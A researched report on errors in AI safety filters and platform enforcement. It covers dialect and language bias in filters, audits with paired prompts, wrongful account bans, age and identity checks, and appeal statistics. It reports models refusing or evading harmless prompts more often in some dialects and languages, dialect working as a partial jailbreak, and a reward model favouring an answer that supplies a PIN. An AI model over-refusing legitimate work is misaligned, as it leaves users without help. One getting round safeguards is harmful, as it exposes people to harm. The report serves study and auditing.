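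OpenAI's filter made the opposite error, missing more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. It also caught 24% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 32% in standard German, and did slightly worse in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic. This leaves dialect speakers less protected from harmful images. It may also endanger other people, since attackers can use a chatbot to write in a dialect they don't speak.

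Safeguards that change the image instead of blocking the prompt can affect dialect speakers very differently depending on their design. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the numerical form of the prompt, noticeably worsened the match between image and request for 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and for 40% to 50% in the dialects. These figures come from an automatic similarity score, which can't distinguish censorship from a poor picture. Another safeguard, which steers the image while the generator is producing it, noticeably worsened the match for less than 1% of harmless prompts in every variety.

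The figure for Chicano English is the highest in the table but also one of the least certain. Translation into Chicano English changed the harmless prompts more than translation into any other dialect, by the same numerical measure of meaning. The researchers translated all the prompts back and found little change in meaning, but no native speakers checked the translated prompts. The researchers also could not test commercial image services such as Midjourney.

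Their retraining experiment suggests that adding a small amount of dialect data may reduce the problem. A classifier trained only on standard English had false-positive rates for the dialects that differed from its standard English rate by an average of 11 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the average gap fell to about 0.1 points. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect, and real speakers would probably benefit less.

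### Dialect, stated identity and model refusals

Dialect can also influence a chatbot's own answers through training. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the chatbot learns to give ones that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. When software had converted the texts into African American English, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Such errors can weaken protection as well as helpfulness. For a question about a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the texts were in standard English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when they were in African American English.

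The evidence that reward models score African American English lower than standard English is weaker. All 17 models gave higher scores to standard English when software had produced the dialect version. On texts that people had written, only six gave significantly higher scores to standard English, while nine gave higher scores to African American English. The texts in this second test were not answers to a question, which may have affected the scores.

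In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared prompts written in a dialect with prompts that stated an identity. They asked two open-weight models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

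Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times. Only 38 of these responses were explicit policy refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 16 times when it was in Singaporean English.

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets round the model's safeguards, but for African American English, their own control suggests that leaving out the biography made the difference. Gemma evaded only 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no biography, slightly less often than with the dialect. The comparison between stated identities is more convincing because only one word changed. Claiming to be Black raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with claiming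 to be White.

Reducing refusals overall doesn't necessarily make them fairer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. Training aimed at fairness cut the rates to 5.5% and 2.9%. Speakers of African American English would be refused far less often than before, but almost twice as often as speakers of standard English.

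### Languages other than English

In African languages, some filters mostly miss harm and others mostly block legitimate use. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in ten languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. The AI model Grok 3 wrote safe and unsafe prompts about the same local situations, and native speakers labeled them.

- **Missed harm:** Meta's Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let unsafe prompts through.
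- **Over-blocking:** The other specialised filters tended to flag safe prompts.

Commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic raised far fewer false alarms and missed far less harm when asked to classify the prompts. A Hausa speaker's experience may therefore depend on which filter a company installs. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in English but often missed harm in African languages. A filter that relies on familiar English words would make both errors.

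Safety training can also fail to carry over from one language to another, so that the model itself refuses less often. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 100 prompts in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 had the highest refusal rate of the four in Somali, at 60%.

Models refuse harmless requests at different rates in different languages, and the rate is not always lowest in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured refusals of harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Olmo refused 10% in English, 45% in Arabic and 48% in Czech, while Apertus refused 21% in English and 5% in Estonian. Additional safety training in many languages brought most of the non-English rates for Apertus and Llama close to zero. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models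 to remove the hate from hateful texts, which is a legitimate task. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and the length of the texts did not explain the difference.

Refusal rates can also miss some of the harm to users. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused about half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and six African languages. But they gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages. Those answers also leave the user without help, but the refusal rate doesn't count them.

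The gap may be small for strong models on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused none of the medical questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Auditing with paired prompts

All these studies tested filters and models, not what happens to a platform's users. No large AI platform appears to publish figures on its blocks or bans by dialect or language. Individual complaints, such as those about Claude Code blocking prompts in Russian, can't substitute for those figures. None of the studies tested dialects on the biology and cybersecurity filters that have caused many complaints from professionals.

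Platforms could count flags by language fairly easily, since software can identify most major languages. Dialect is harder because users rarely state it and many switch between varieties. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a Twitter collection that identified likely speakers by their location and network. An AI company that identified speakers this way would be guessing its customers' race, which many would resent.

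The company would also have to decide which flags were wrong, and its reviewers might share the bias that Sap et al. found among labellers. Even with perfect data, the company might be unable to equalise every error rate across groups.

An audit with paired prompts avoids these difficulties. The auditor writes a harmless request in standard English and again in the dialect, submits both, and records which ones the filter flags. There is no need to know anything about real users, because the auditor already knows the dialect and the purpose of each request. If *b* is the number of pairs in which the filter flags only the dialect version, *c* the number in which it flags only the standard version, and *n* the total number of pairs, then:

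difference in false-positive rate = (b − c) ÷ n

Suppose the filter flags only the dialect version in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the standard version in 20. The false-positive rate is then 4 percentage points higher for the dialect. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used, checks whether chance could explain such a result. The test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), where b and c are the two counts, and it equals 20 here. Values above about 3.8 are significant at the usual 5% level.

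Filters that rarely flag anything need much larger audits. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of standard requests and 0.1% of dialect requests, 10,000 pairs would produce about five flags on the standard requests and ten on the dialect requests. The test statistic would be about 1.7, too low for the auditor to rule out chance, even though the filter makes twice as many errors on the dialect. With 100,000 pairs, the statistic would be about 17.

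The dialect and standard English versions also have to mean the same thing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a check in which a model translates real tweets from the dialect into standard English and then back. The researchers keep only the tweets for which the model under test gives the original and the back-translation the same label. If that model labels the standard English version differently, dialect is a more likely cause than a translation error. Three native speakers also checked a sample of 2,000.

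Auditors should vary the wording of their instructions too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older models refused more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. In one task, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of such prompts. An effect that large could hide a difference of a few percentage points between dialects.

An auditor can learn little about bans from paired prompts, because bans can depend on an account's history, location and payments. To study bans, the auditor would have to run matched accounts for weeks, and the platform might ban those accounts for being fake.

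## Wrongful account bans and reports to authorities

A ban shuts a person out of all their harmless uses and past work, whereas a user can reword a single blocked request or take it to another model. Because the company is judging an account, it can also act on signals unrelated to what anyone typed.

OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists some of these signals, including sign-ins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous logins. The alerts are often only cautionary, but OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects someone has taken it over, and may deactivate one for shared API keys or an unfinished identity check. Someone who travels, works on several computers and uses a VPN, which hides a user's location, can produce several of these signals without misusing the platform.

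Banned users therefore find it hard to work out what went wrong. Someone whose question about a virus sets off a filter can guess the reason, but a banned user may have months of messages, logins and payments to consider, and an email that names only a broad category of violation. The best evidence of the cause is a statement from the company, which companies seldom give.

### Two mistakes that companies admitted

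On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts. OpenAI's status notice describes the cause only as "an issue", so it could have been a misuse monitor or an ordinary software fault. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions almost two hours later. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the incident ended at 16:09, after OpenAI had restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

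Other people who lost accounts that day could not find out whether the same fault was responsible, because only OpenAI has the information needed to tell. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's support staff confirmed to the user rvarella that a "known issue" had caused wrongful deactivations, but later said that the company had reviewed this account and would not restore it. They gave no reason. In another thread, *Account Suspension Appeal*, the student Kanon0917 gives the time of the ban as 17:53 UTC. That is more than an hour and a half after the incident ended, so if both times are right, this ban may have had a different cause.

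Google explained more about the suspension of the developer Noah in November. It blamed its anti-hijacking systems, whereas many developers had assumed that using Google's AI had put his account at risk. Google compared these systems to a bank's fraud monitoring and conceded that they produce false positives in rare cases.

Sharma reports that when people misuse Gemini or the coding app, Google's standard approach is to warn them and then disable only that service. This limits the damage when a misuse monitor makes a mistake. But if the anti-hijacking systems make a mistake, a user can still lose their email, photos and files, as well as the ability to reset passwords for every other service registered to that email address.

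Google also promised to let more people lift a suspension themselves by confirming a code sent to their phone. The code is good evidence that the owner still controls the account, so this remedy suits the error. It would not help someone wrongly banned for writing malware, because an actual malware author could confirm the code too.

### Adults whom the platform takes for minors

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. Its *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show "indicators of minor activity". Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5* traces the policy to an announcement in December 2025. Anthropic's page doesn't list the indicators, but a teacher who pastes in pupils' homework might trigger some of them.

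The user receives a link to Yoti, a company that checks ages. They can take a selfie for software to estimate their age, photograph an identity document, or use Yoti's app. If they pass, Anthropic reinstates the account. Yoti deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

Even an accurate age detector would disable many adults' accounts. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of adults. It would disable the accounts of 1,600 minors and 980 adults, so 38% of the disabled accounts would belong to adults. Most of these adults could regain access quickly, which makes the error far less serious than a permanent ban. The harm would fall mainly on adults who look young and have no identity document, and on those who refuse a face scan. Anthropic's enforcement figures don't include the number of adults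 it has flagged.

Some age errors come from another company's records. Laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share the results with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that someone the store has identified as under 18 may be unable to sign in to Claude's mobile app.

Companies can also check a user's age before cutting off access. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete its age check before disabling their accounts. An adult who responds in time loses only a few minutes and some privacy, but a child can keep using the service for two months.

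### Identity checks and Russian passports

Anthropic's identity checks are more intrusive than its age checks. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital driving licences or student cards. Persona, an outside contractor, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

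Anthropic may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain features or during routine checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower description from company spokesperson Michael Aciman, who said the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it let them appeal instead of being suspended outright. For a wrongly flagged user, this is better than suspension as long as passing the check clears the flag.

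Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) gathered complaints from people who said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK adds that the subscriber in New Zealand held a four-year visa and had paid for Claude two days before the suspension. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed the findings. The message didn't identify the signals.

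Anthropic has not confirmed the cause of the bans. Its systems may have treated a Russian passport as a sign of the user's location. Alternatively, the users may have signed up before leaving Russia, and Anthropic prohibits accounts created from unsupported locations. In that case, the bans would follow its written rules, even though the users now live where Claude is available.

In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off people who work for Russian companies, even from abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that the employer rule dates from the previous year. The rule wouldn't explain the suspension of a Russian citizen who works for a New Zealand firm.

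Chinese users' experience is some evidence against a blanket ban by nationality. China is also on Anthropic's list of unsupported regions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others lost theirs. One user passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. Anthropic may treat Russian passports differently. It had not released total numbers of identity checks or account closures.

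These users could have lost their accounts if they refused the check, but the document that was supposed to clear them may have been used against them. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations. The second purpose is so broad that users can't predict what will happen after they submit a passport.

### Bans without a public explanation

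In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at the company Belo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), an email cited a breach of the usage policy without giving details, and Belo could respond only through an online form. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and the company regained access after 15 hours.

Tom's Hardware reports that the only apparent justification for the ban was a false positive, probably by an automated system, but it quotes no statement from Anthropic. The reversal suggests that the ban was a mistake, but doesn't show whether one employee's conversation, a payment, a login or something else triggered it. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without the publicity.

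A larger wave of complaints followed at OpenAI on 7 and 8 November, some from subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the ban of a Pro subscriber who had joined OpenAI's access programme for security professionals and signed in with a physical security key. The user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban. If this is true, verified access didn't protect the user from losing the whole account at once.

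Another Pro subscriber said that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied having any other account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish a reason for the wave of bans or the number of accounts affected.

One theory is that OpenAI was acting against resellers and people who share subscriptions. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that the bans mostly hit accounts registered in bulk, accounts bought in cheaper regions and accounts that shared a payment card or device. It also mentions a recent OpenAI document on card and device limits. The report relies on users and unnamed industry sources, so the theory is unconfirmed, but it would explain how strangers came to be linked, since two customers of the same reseller might unknowingly share a card. If the first ban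 in a group of linked accounts was wrong, the bans based on it probably are too.

Posts on OpenAI's forum describe many other bans, but they give only the user's side, and OpenAI declines to discuss individual cases there. One recruiter reported losing an account for "cyber abuse" after pasting in résumés. Another user, the developer jungwuk, described a ban in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*. jungwuk first suspected that the cause was a chat moderation bot instructed to delete sexual content involving children, but in a later post blamed a malicious player on their Minecraft server, whose message had passed through the account for translation.

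Both explanations are technically plausible. A monitor that checks only the text sent from an account may not detect that a stranger wrote it, or that the account's owner was trying to remove such content. But users who confidently explain why a monitor failed are often guessing, and this developer gave two different explanations in one thread. OpenAI confirmed neither and rejected the appeal.

### What a banned user loses

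The most obvious loss is money. In *Account Deactivated in Error* (2026), a British developer describes losing access to a $200 Pro plan bought in March. *Account deactivated after 6 hours* describes a Pro account that an employer had paid for and that lasted about eight days. Some users also have a prepaid balance, which can include gift-card funds and billing adjustments, according to OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance*.

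Banned users can't count on getting their subscription fees back. ConductAtlas' *Age Restriction and Minor Exclusion*, a third-party summary of Claude's terms, describes these fees as generally non-refundable. OpenAI's page on deactivation and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* explain how to contest a ban, but neither promises a refund or compensation for lost work, even for a wrongful ban.

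OpenAI dealt with subscriptions and credits after its mistake on 5 June, but reinstatement doesn't always restore everything. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article by a VPN review site, relays the story of a user who lost an account in another wave later that month. OpenAI apologised and restored the account, but on the free plan.

For many people, losing their past work is worse than losing the subscription. Kanon0917 had kept outlines for a research paper and the AI's analysis of experimental data in ChatGPT, and could not consult them while writing the paper. Other users lost notes and diaries. ChatGPT's export tool works only for people who are logged in, so users cannot use it after they are banned. OpenAI's support staff told rvarella to request the data through the company's privacy portal instead.

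Anthropic handles this better by letting people with banned Free, Pro or Max accounts log in and export their data without contacting anyone, although it may restrict what they can download depending on the violation. Old conversations give most misusers little new help, so allowing exports reduces the harm of a wrongful ban at almost no risk to the public. The restriction is reasonable when the account may hold illegal images or instructions for a weapon, but it also means that someone wrongly accused of the worst violations may recover the least data.

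An export doesn't restore a working system. Belo's staff reportedly depended on custom instructions and Claude's connections to their other software, as well as past conversations. A company can keep a second AI service as a backup, but it then has to pay for and maintain both.

Bans also affect the account holder's clients and colleagues. The British developer ran applications whose customers used OpenAI's models through the developer's account, and suspected that some customers' location had caused the ban. If so, the ban also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. In the thread about the employer-paid account, another user says that a second account on the same email domain also stopped working immediately.

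Some bans also come with a serious accusation. A user banned for child sexual exploitation loses a tool, as someone banned for sharing an account does, but may also fear a police investigation and be unable to ask an employer for help. The user jungwuk offered chat logs to OpenAI as proof of innocence but failed to overturn the ban.

Social media companies have made similar errors in public. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material and restored them only when The New York Times intervened. Nobody else sees a ChatGPT account disappear, so a ban there probably does less damage to a person's reputation unless the accusation reaches an employer or the police.

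Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If that is right, replacing the tools with people would harm more users and miss more abuse. But Meta has not disclosed how many mistakes the staff make, so 13% fewer could still mean many wrongful bans.

### Reports that leave the platform

A company can reverse a ban, but it can't take back what it has told an authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both report suspected child sexual abuse to the US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It doesn't give separate totals for reports that came from hash-matching and from classifiers.

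Anthropic does separate them. It made 15,079 reports in the same period.

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports, January–June 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-matching with known images | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other cases, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not accounted for in the breakdown | 254 | 1.7% |

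Hash matching and classifiers make different mistakes. A hash match would lead to a wrong report only if the database contained an error or two different images happened to match. A classifier evaluates new images, so it could mislabel a parent's photograph of a child's rash as abuse, or an adult as a teenager. It can also find a child whom nobody has yet identified as a victim.

Neither company publishes an error rate for its reports. As an illustration, if 1% of Anthropic's classifier reports were wrong, there would be about 20 false reports in six months, and at 10% there would be about 200. Anthropic doesn't state on its transparency page whether a person checks the classifier's findings before the company reports them, which would greatly affect the number of false reports.

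The rate of mistaken bans at these companies is a poor guide to the rate of errors in these reports. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same half-year, about 750 for every report it made to NCMEC, so nearly all its bans must have had other causes. A high rate of mistakes among bans for location or spam would be little evidence about the accuracy of the classifier for abuse images.

OpenAI's rule for reporting threats of violence to the police requires an imminent and credible risk, which leaves more room for judgement. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't give the number of these reports. It lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. But the authorities contacted OpenAI first in those cases, so the figures don't measure how often OpenAI's own monitoring led it to contact the police.

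A wrongful referral could bring police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or venting after an argument. A missed threat could lead to a death, and a missed abuse image could leave a child with an abuser. Those stakes justify reporting on weaker evidence than a court would need to convict, but it still matters how often the reports are wrong. Companies could at least publish the share of automated detections that their reviewers reject and the number of reports they later withdraw. The full error rate would be harder to establish because it depends on what investigators find, which the company may never learn.

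## How appeals work and what their results show

A company can undo a wrongful ban, but usually only after the banned user appeals. AI companies don't publish error rates for bans, so appeals provide the closest thing to a public record of mistaken bans.

### From the notice to the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI take appeals through online forms. Google does too, according to *Your account is disabled*, which covers bans from a whole Google account.

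| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the user finds out** | A restricted-account screen after logging in | A login error, often with an email | An explanation after signing in, sometimes with an email or text |
| **Where to appeal** | A form on the same screen | A link in the email, or a general web form | A "Start Appeal" button after signing in |
| **Who reviews** | The Safeguards team | A human agent, according to a 2024 statement | Not stated for a first appeal; a Google reviewer for a second |
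| **Promised time** | None; replies are slower than normal | "As promptly as possible" | None |
| **Second appeal** | None described | None described | Yes, for some violations |

Users can't answer an accusation if they don't know what it is. When OpenAI deactivated rvarella's account, the user saw a login error about a "deleted or deactivated" account and received an email about activity that OpenAI's policies don't permit. Google gave the developer Noah a more specific accusation to rebut, although it was wrong. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google told him his account appeared to belong to a group of accounts used to break its rules, and that a bot might have created it. Google also said it would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027.

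OpenAI commits to very little in its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), stating only that it "may" notify users of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes a notice with no appeal link, only a suggestion to contact the help centre. People who can't access the email can use OpenAI's general form, but they have to find the form first. OpenAI also asks for the account's user and organisation IDs, which someone who is locked out may struggle to look up.

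In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals and that the violations behind a ban have typically been reviewed manually as well. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) relays reports from some users banned in November 2026 that their appeals were rejected within minutes, which gave them reason to doubt OpenAI's account. Software could reject an appeal that quickly, but so could a person who thought the case was obvious.

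Google reviews up to two appeals for some violations. The user can add information in the second appeal, and Google closes any further appeals. Google mentions a human reviewer only for the second appeal, so software may decide some first appeals, though Google doesn't confirm this.

Suspensions from Google's developer services go through separate appeals, and posts on its forums describe frustrating ones. The user in *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* expected an answer within two business days and had none after two weeks. Another, in *Requesting Help*, had to explain the case in 500 characters and was still waiting after ten days. A third, in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, was given a checkbox but no space to explain. People whose appeals go smoothly rarely post about them, so these waits may not be typical.

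Most false positives are never appealed. Anthropic's appeals page covers bans, warnings and organisations on hold, but it describes no way to contest a blocked message or a fallback. For most of these, the user has only a feedback button, which may help the company retune a classifier, but nobody rules on the user's case. This is reasonable when a user loses a single answer, since rephrasing the question takes less time than an appeal, but it does little for a biologist whose work the filter blocks every day.

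Users can contest warnings by email at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains that its users can do so through the ban appeal form. OpenAI's 2024 report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends the warnings, and the company may close accounts for repeated misuse. Contesting a wrong warning may be worth the trouble, because it could otherwise count towards a ban.

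### Anthropic's record over two years

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The series starts with the second half of 2024, and Anthropic added the first half of 2026 in July.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
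| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two half-years, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, but those who did were about three times as likely to have their bans reversed.

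Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number grew, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes. It may also have made one large error and corrected it in bulk, in which case the higher rate for the half-year would be weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary bans.

The mix of bans may have changed too. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for these bans. In its next report, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Users can probably disprove a wrong claim about their location more easily than an accusation of fraud. But the overturn rate barely moved in the half-year when the wording changed, so the new wording alone doesn't explain the later jump. Adults reinstated after an age check could explain part of the rise if Anthropic counts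 them as successful appeals.

Anthropic may receive an appeal in June and decide it in July, so some of the reversals in a half-year's figures belong to appeals from the previous half-year. When appeals are growing fast and reviewers are behind, many recent appeals are still waiting for a decision, so the eventual success rate for appeals filed in early 2026 could be higher than 11%.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

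Anthropic overturned 11% of the bans that users appealed, but the error rate for all bans may be different. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they probably differ from the rest. A spammer with a thousand accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal a ban on one of them. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 securities filing that banned users may return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). If wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal, the overturn rate will tend to be higher than the error rate for all bans.

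But some rule-breakers have a lot to lose. In the same filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A reseller with a profitable set of accounts might well appeal, since filling in a form takes almost no effort. Appeals like that lower the overturn rate even if the reviewers handle every case correctly.

Dividing reversals by bans gives 0.37% for the first half of 2026, which is more likely to understate the rate of wrongful bans than to overstate it. The calculation counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned. Some wrongly banned users will have had a free account with nothing important in it, and others will have switched to a competitor or failed to find the appeal form. Reviewers may also repeat the original mistake if they see the same record and apply the same rule. For example, a penetration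 tester's résumé can look suspicious to them too.

Not every reversal corrects an error. In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a thread on Google's AI forum, Google's staff responded to feedback by announcing an automated unban of all accounts recently banned over third-party tools. They did not describe the bans as mistakes, and one user in the thread admitted to having broken the terms unintentionally and asked for a ban to be lifted. If a company counted such an amnesty among its successful appeals, it would appear to have made many more errors than it did.

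If all of Anthropic's 42,000 reversals corrected real mistakes, there were at least 42,000 wrongful bans in six months, but the reversals don't establish a useful maximum. Two hypothetical platforms that each ban a million accounts and never reverse a correct ban show how widely the total can vary.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 4,000 | 14,000 |
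| Rightly banned users who appeal | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| All appeals | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Reversals | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| **Overturn rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Share of bans that are wrong** | **0.5%** | **10%** |
| Wrongly banned users who stay banned | 1,500 | 96,500 |

Platform A and Platform B would publish the same numbers of bans, appeals and reversals, in proportions similar to Anthropic's latest figures, but Platform B wrongly bans 20 times as many users. On Platform A, most wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers recognise seven-eighths of the errors in the appeals they see. On Platform B, only 14% of wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers recognise a quarter of those errors.

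A platform could learn which description fits by re-reviewing a random sample of its bans, whether or not the users had appealed. In a sample of 2,000, careful reviewers would find about 10 wrongful bans on Platform A and about 200 on Platform B, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At 15 minutes a case, the review would take 500 hours, which is very little for a company that bans millions of accounts.

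The re-reviewers would need better evidence than the people who made the original decisions. If re-reviewers on Platform B recognised only 50 of the 200 errors, they would put the error rate at 2.5% instead of 10%. The company could ask the sampled users for their explanations. It could also include accounts it knows are legitimate, to see how often the reviewers wrongly find violations. It should sample each ground for a ban separately. If 95% of bans were for spam bots, a simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 100 other bans, too few to reveal much about mistakes in cybersecurity or child safety cases.

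OpenAI's 2024 report describes an internal check in which human raters periodically review the output of its automated systems. The report's section on accuracy and possible error rates gives a 42% improvement in a moderation model's test score, but that figure doesn't show how many of OpenAI's bans were wrong.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine ChatGPT more closely. In August 2026 the European Commission put it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the three services must comply by January 2027. Their duties include undergoing independent audits and giving approved researchers access to data. However, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is uncertain how far an audit would cover account bans.

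### OpenAI's EU data and the social media figures

OpenAI's headline figures cover government requests and child safety reports but don't include totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI reports complaints from EU users separately, in data tables that the DSA requires. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how it filled in the tables, which anyone calculating reversals per suspension needs to know.

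OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. Suppose it reports 1,000 suspensions, 900 of which were only warnings, and reverses ten. The reversal rate appears to be 1%, but if all ten reversals were among the other 100, the rate for actual suspensions was 10%. OpenAI may also record several actions against one piece of content. Its report covers the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1 as well as ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic reports to the EU only on certain features of Claude.ai. Readers can therefore learn little about which company makes more mistakes by comparing their totals.

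Social media companies and online shops reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed to them, nearly three times Anthropic's latest overturn rate.

The comparison is loose, mainly because the EU total includes decisions about individual pieces of content as well as accounts. A reviewer can often settle a dispute about a photograph by looking at it, but may have to go through months of conversations, logins and payments to judge a ban. Restoring an account is also riskier than restoring a single post, because it gives a possible misuser another chance.

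Reversal rates also vary widely between services. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, according to Maynard's calculations in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. A shop may take down a listing until the seller supplies a missing document and then restore it, which would count as a reversal even if the first decision was correct.

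Counting rules can also distort a rate. *Report Appeals* covers appeals against decisions that Automattic, Tumblr's owner, made on reports from users. Automattic classed 159 of these appeals as invalid and rejected the other two, so the total is either 161 or two, depending on whether invalid appeals count.

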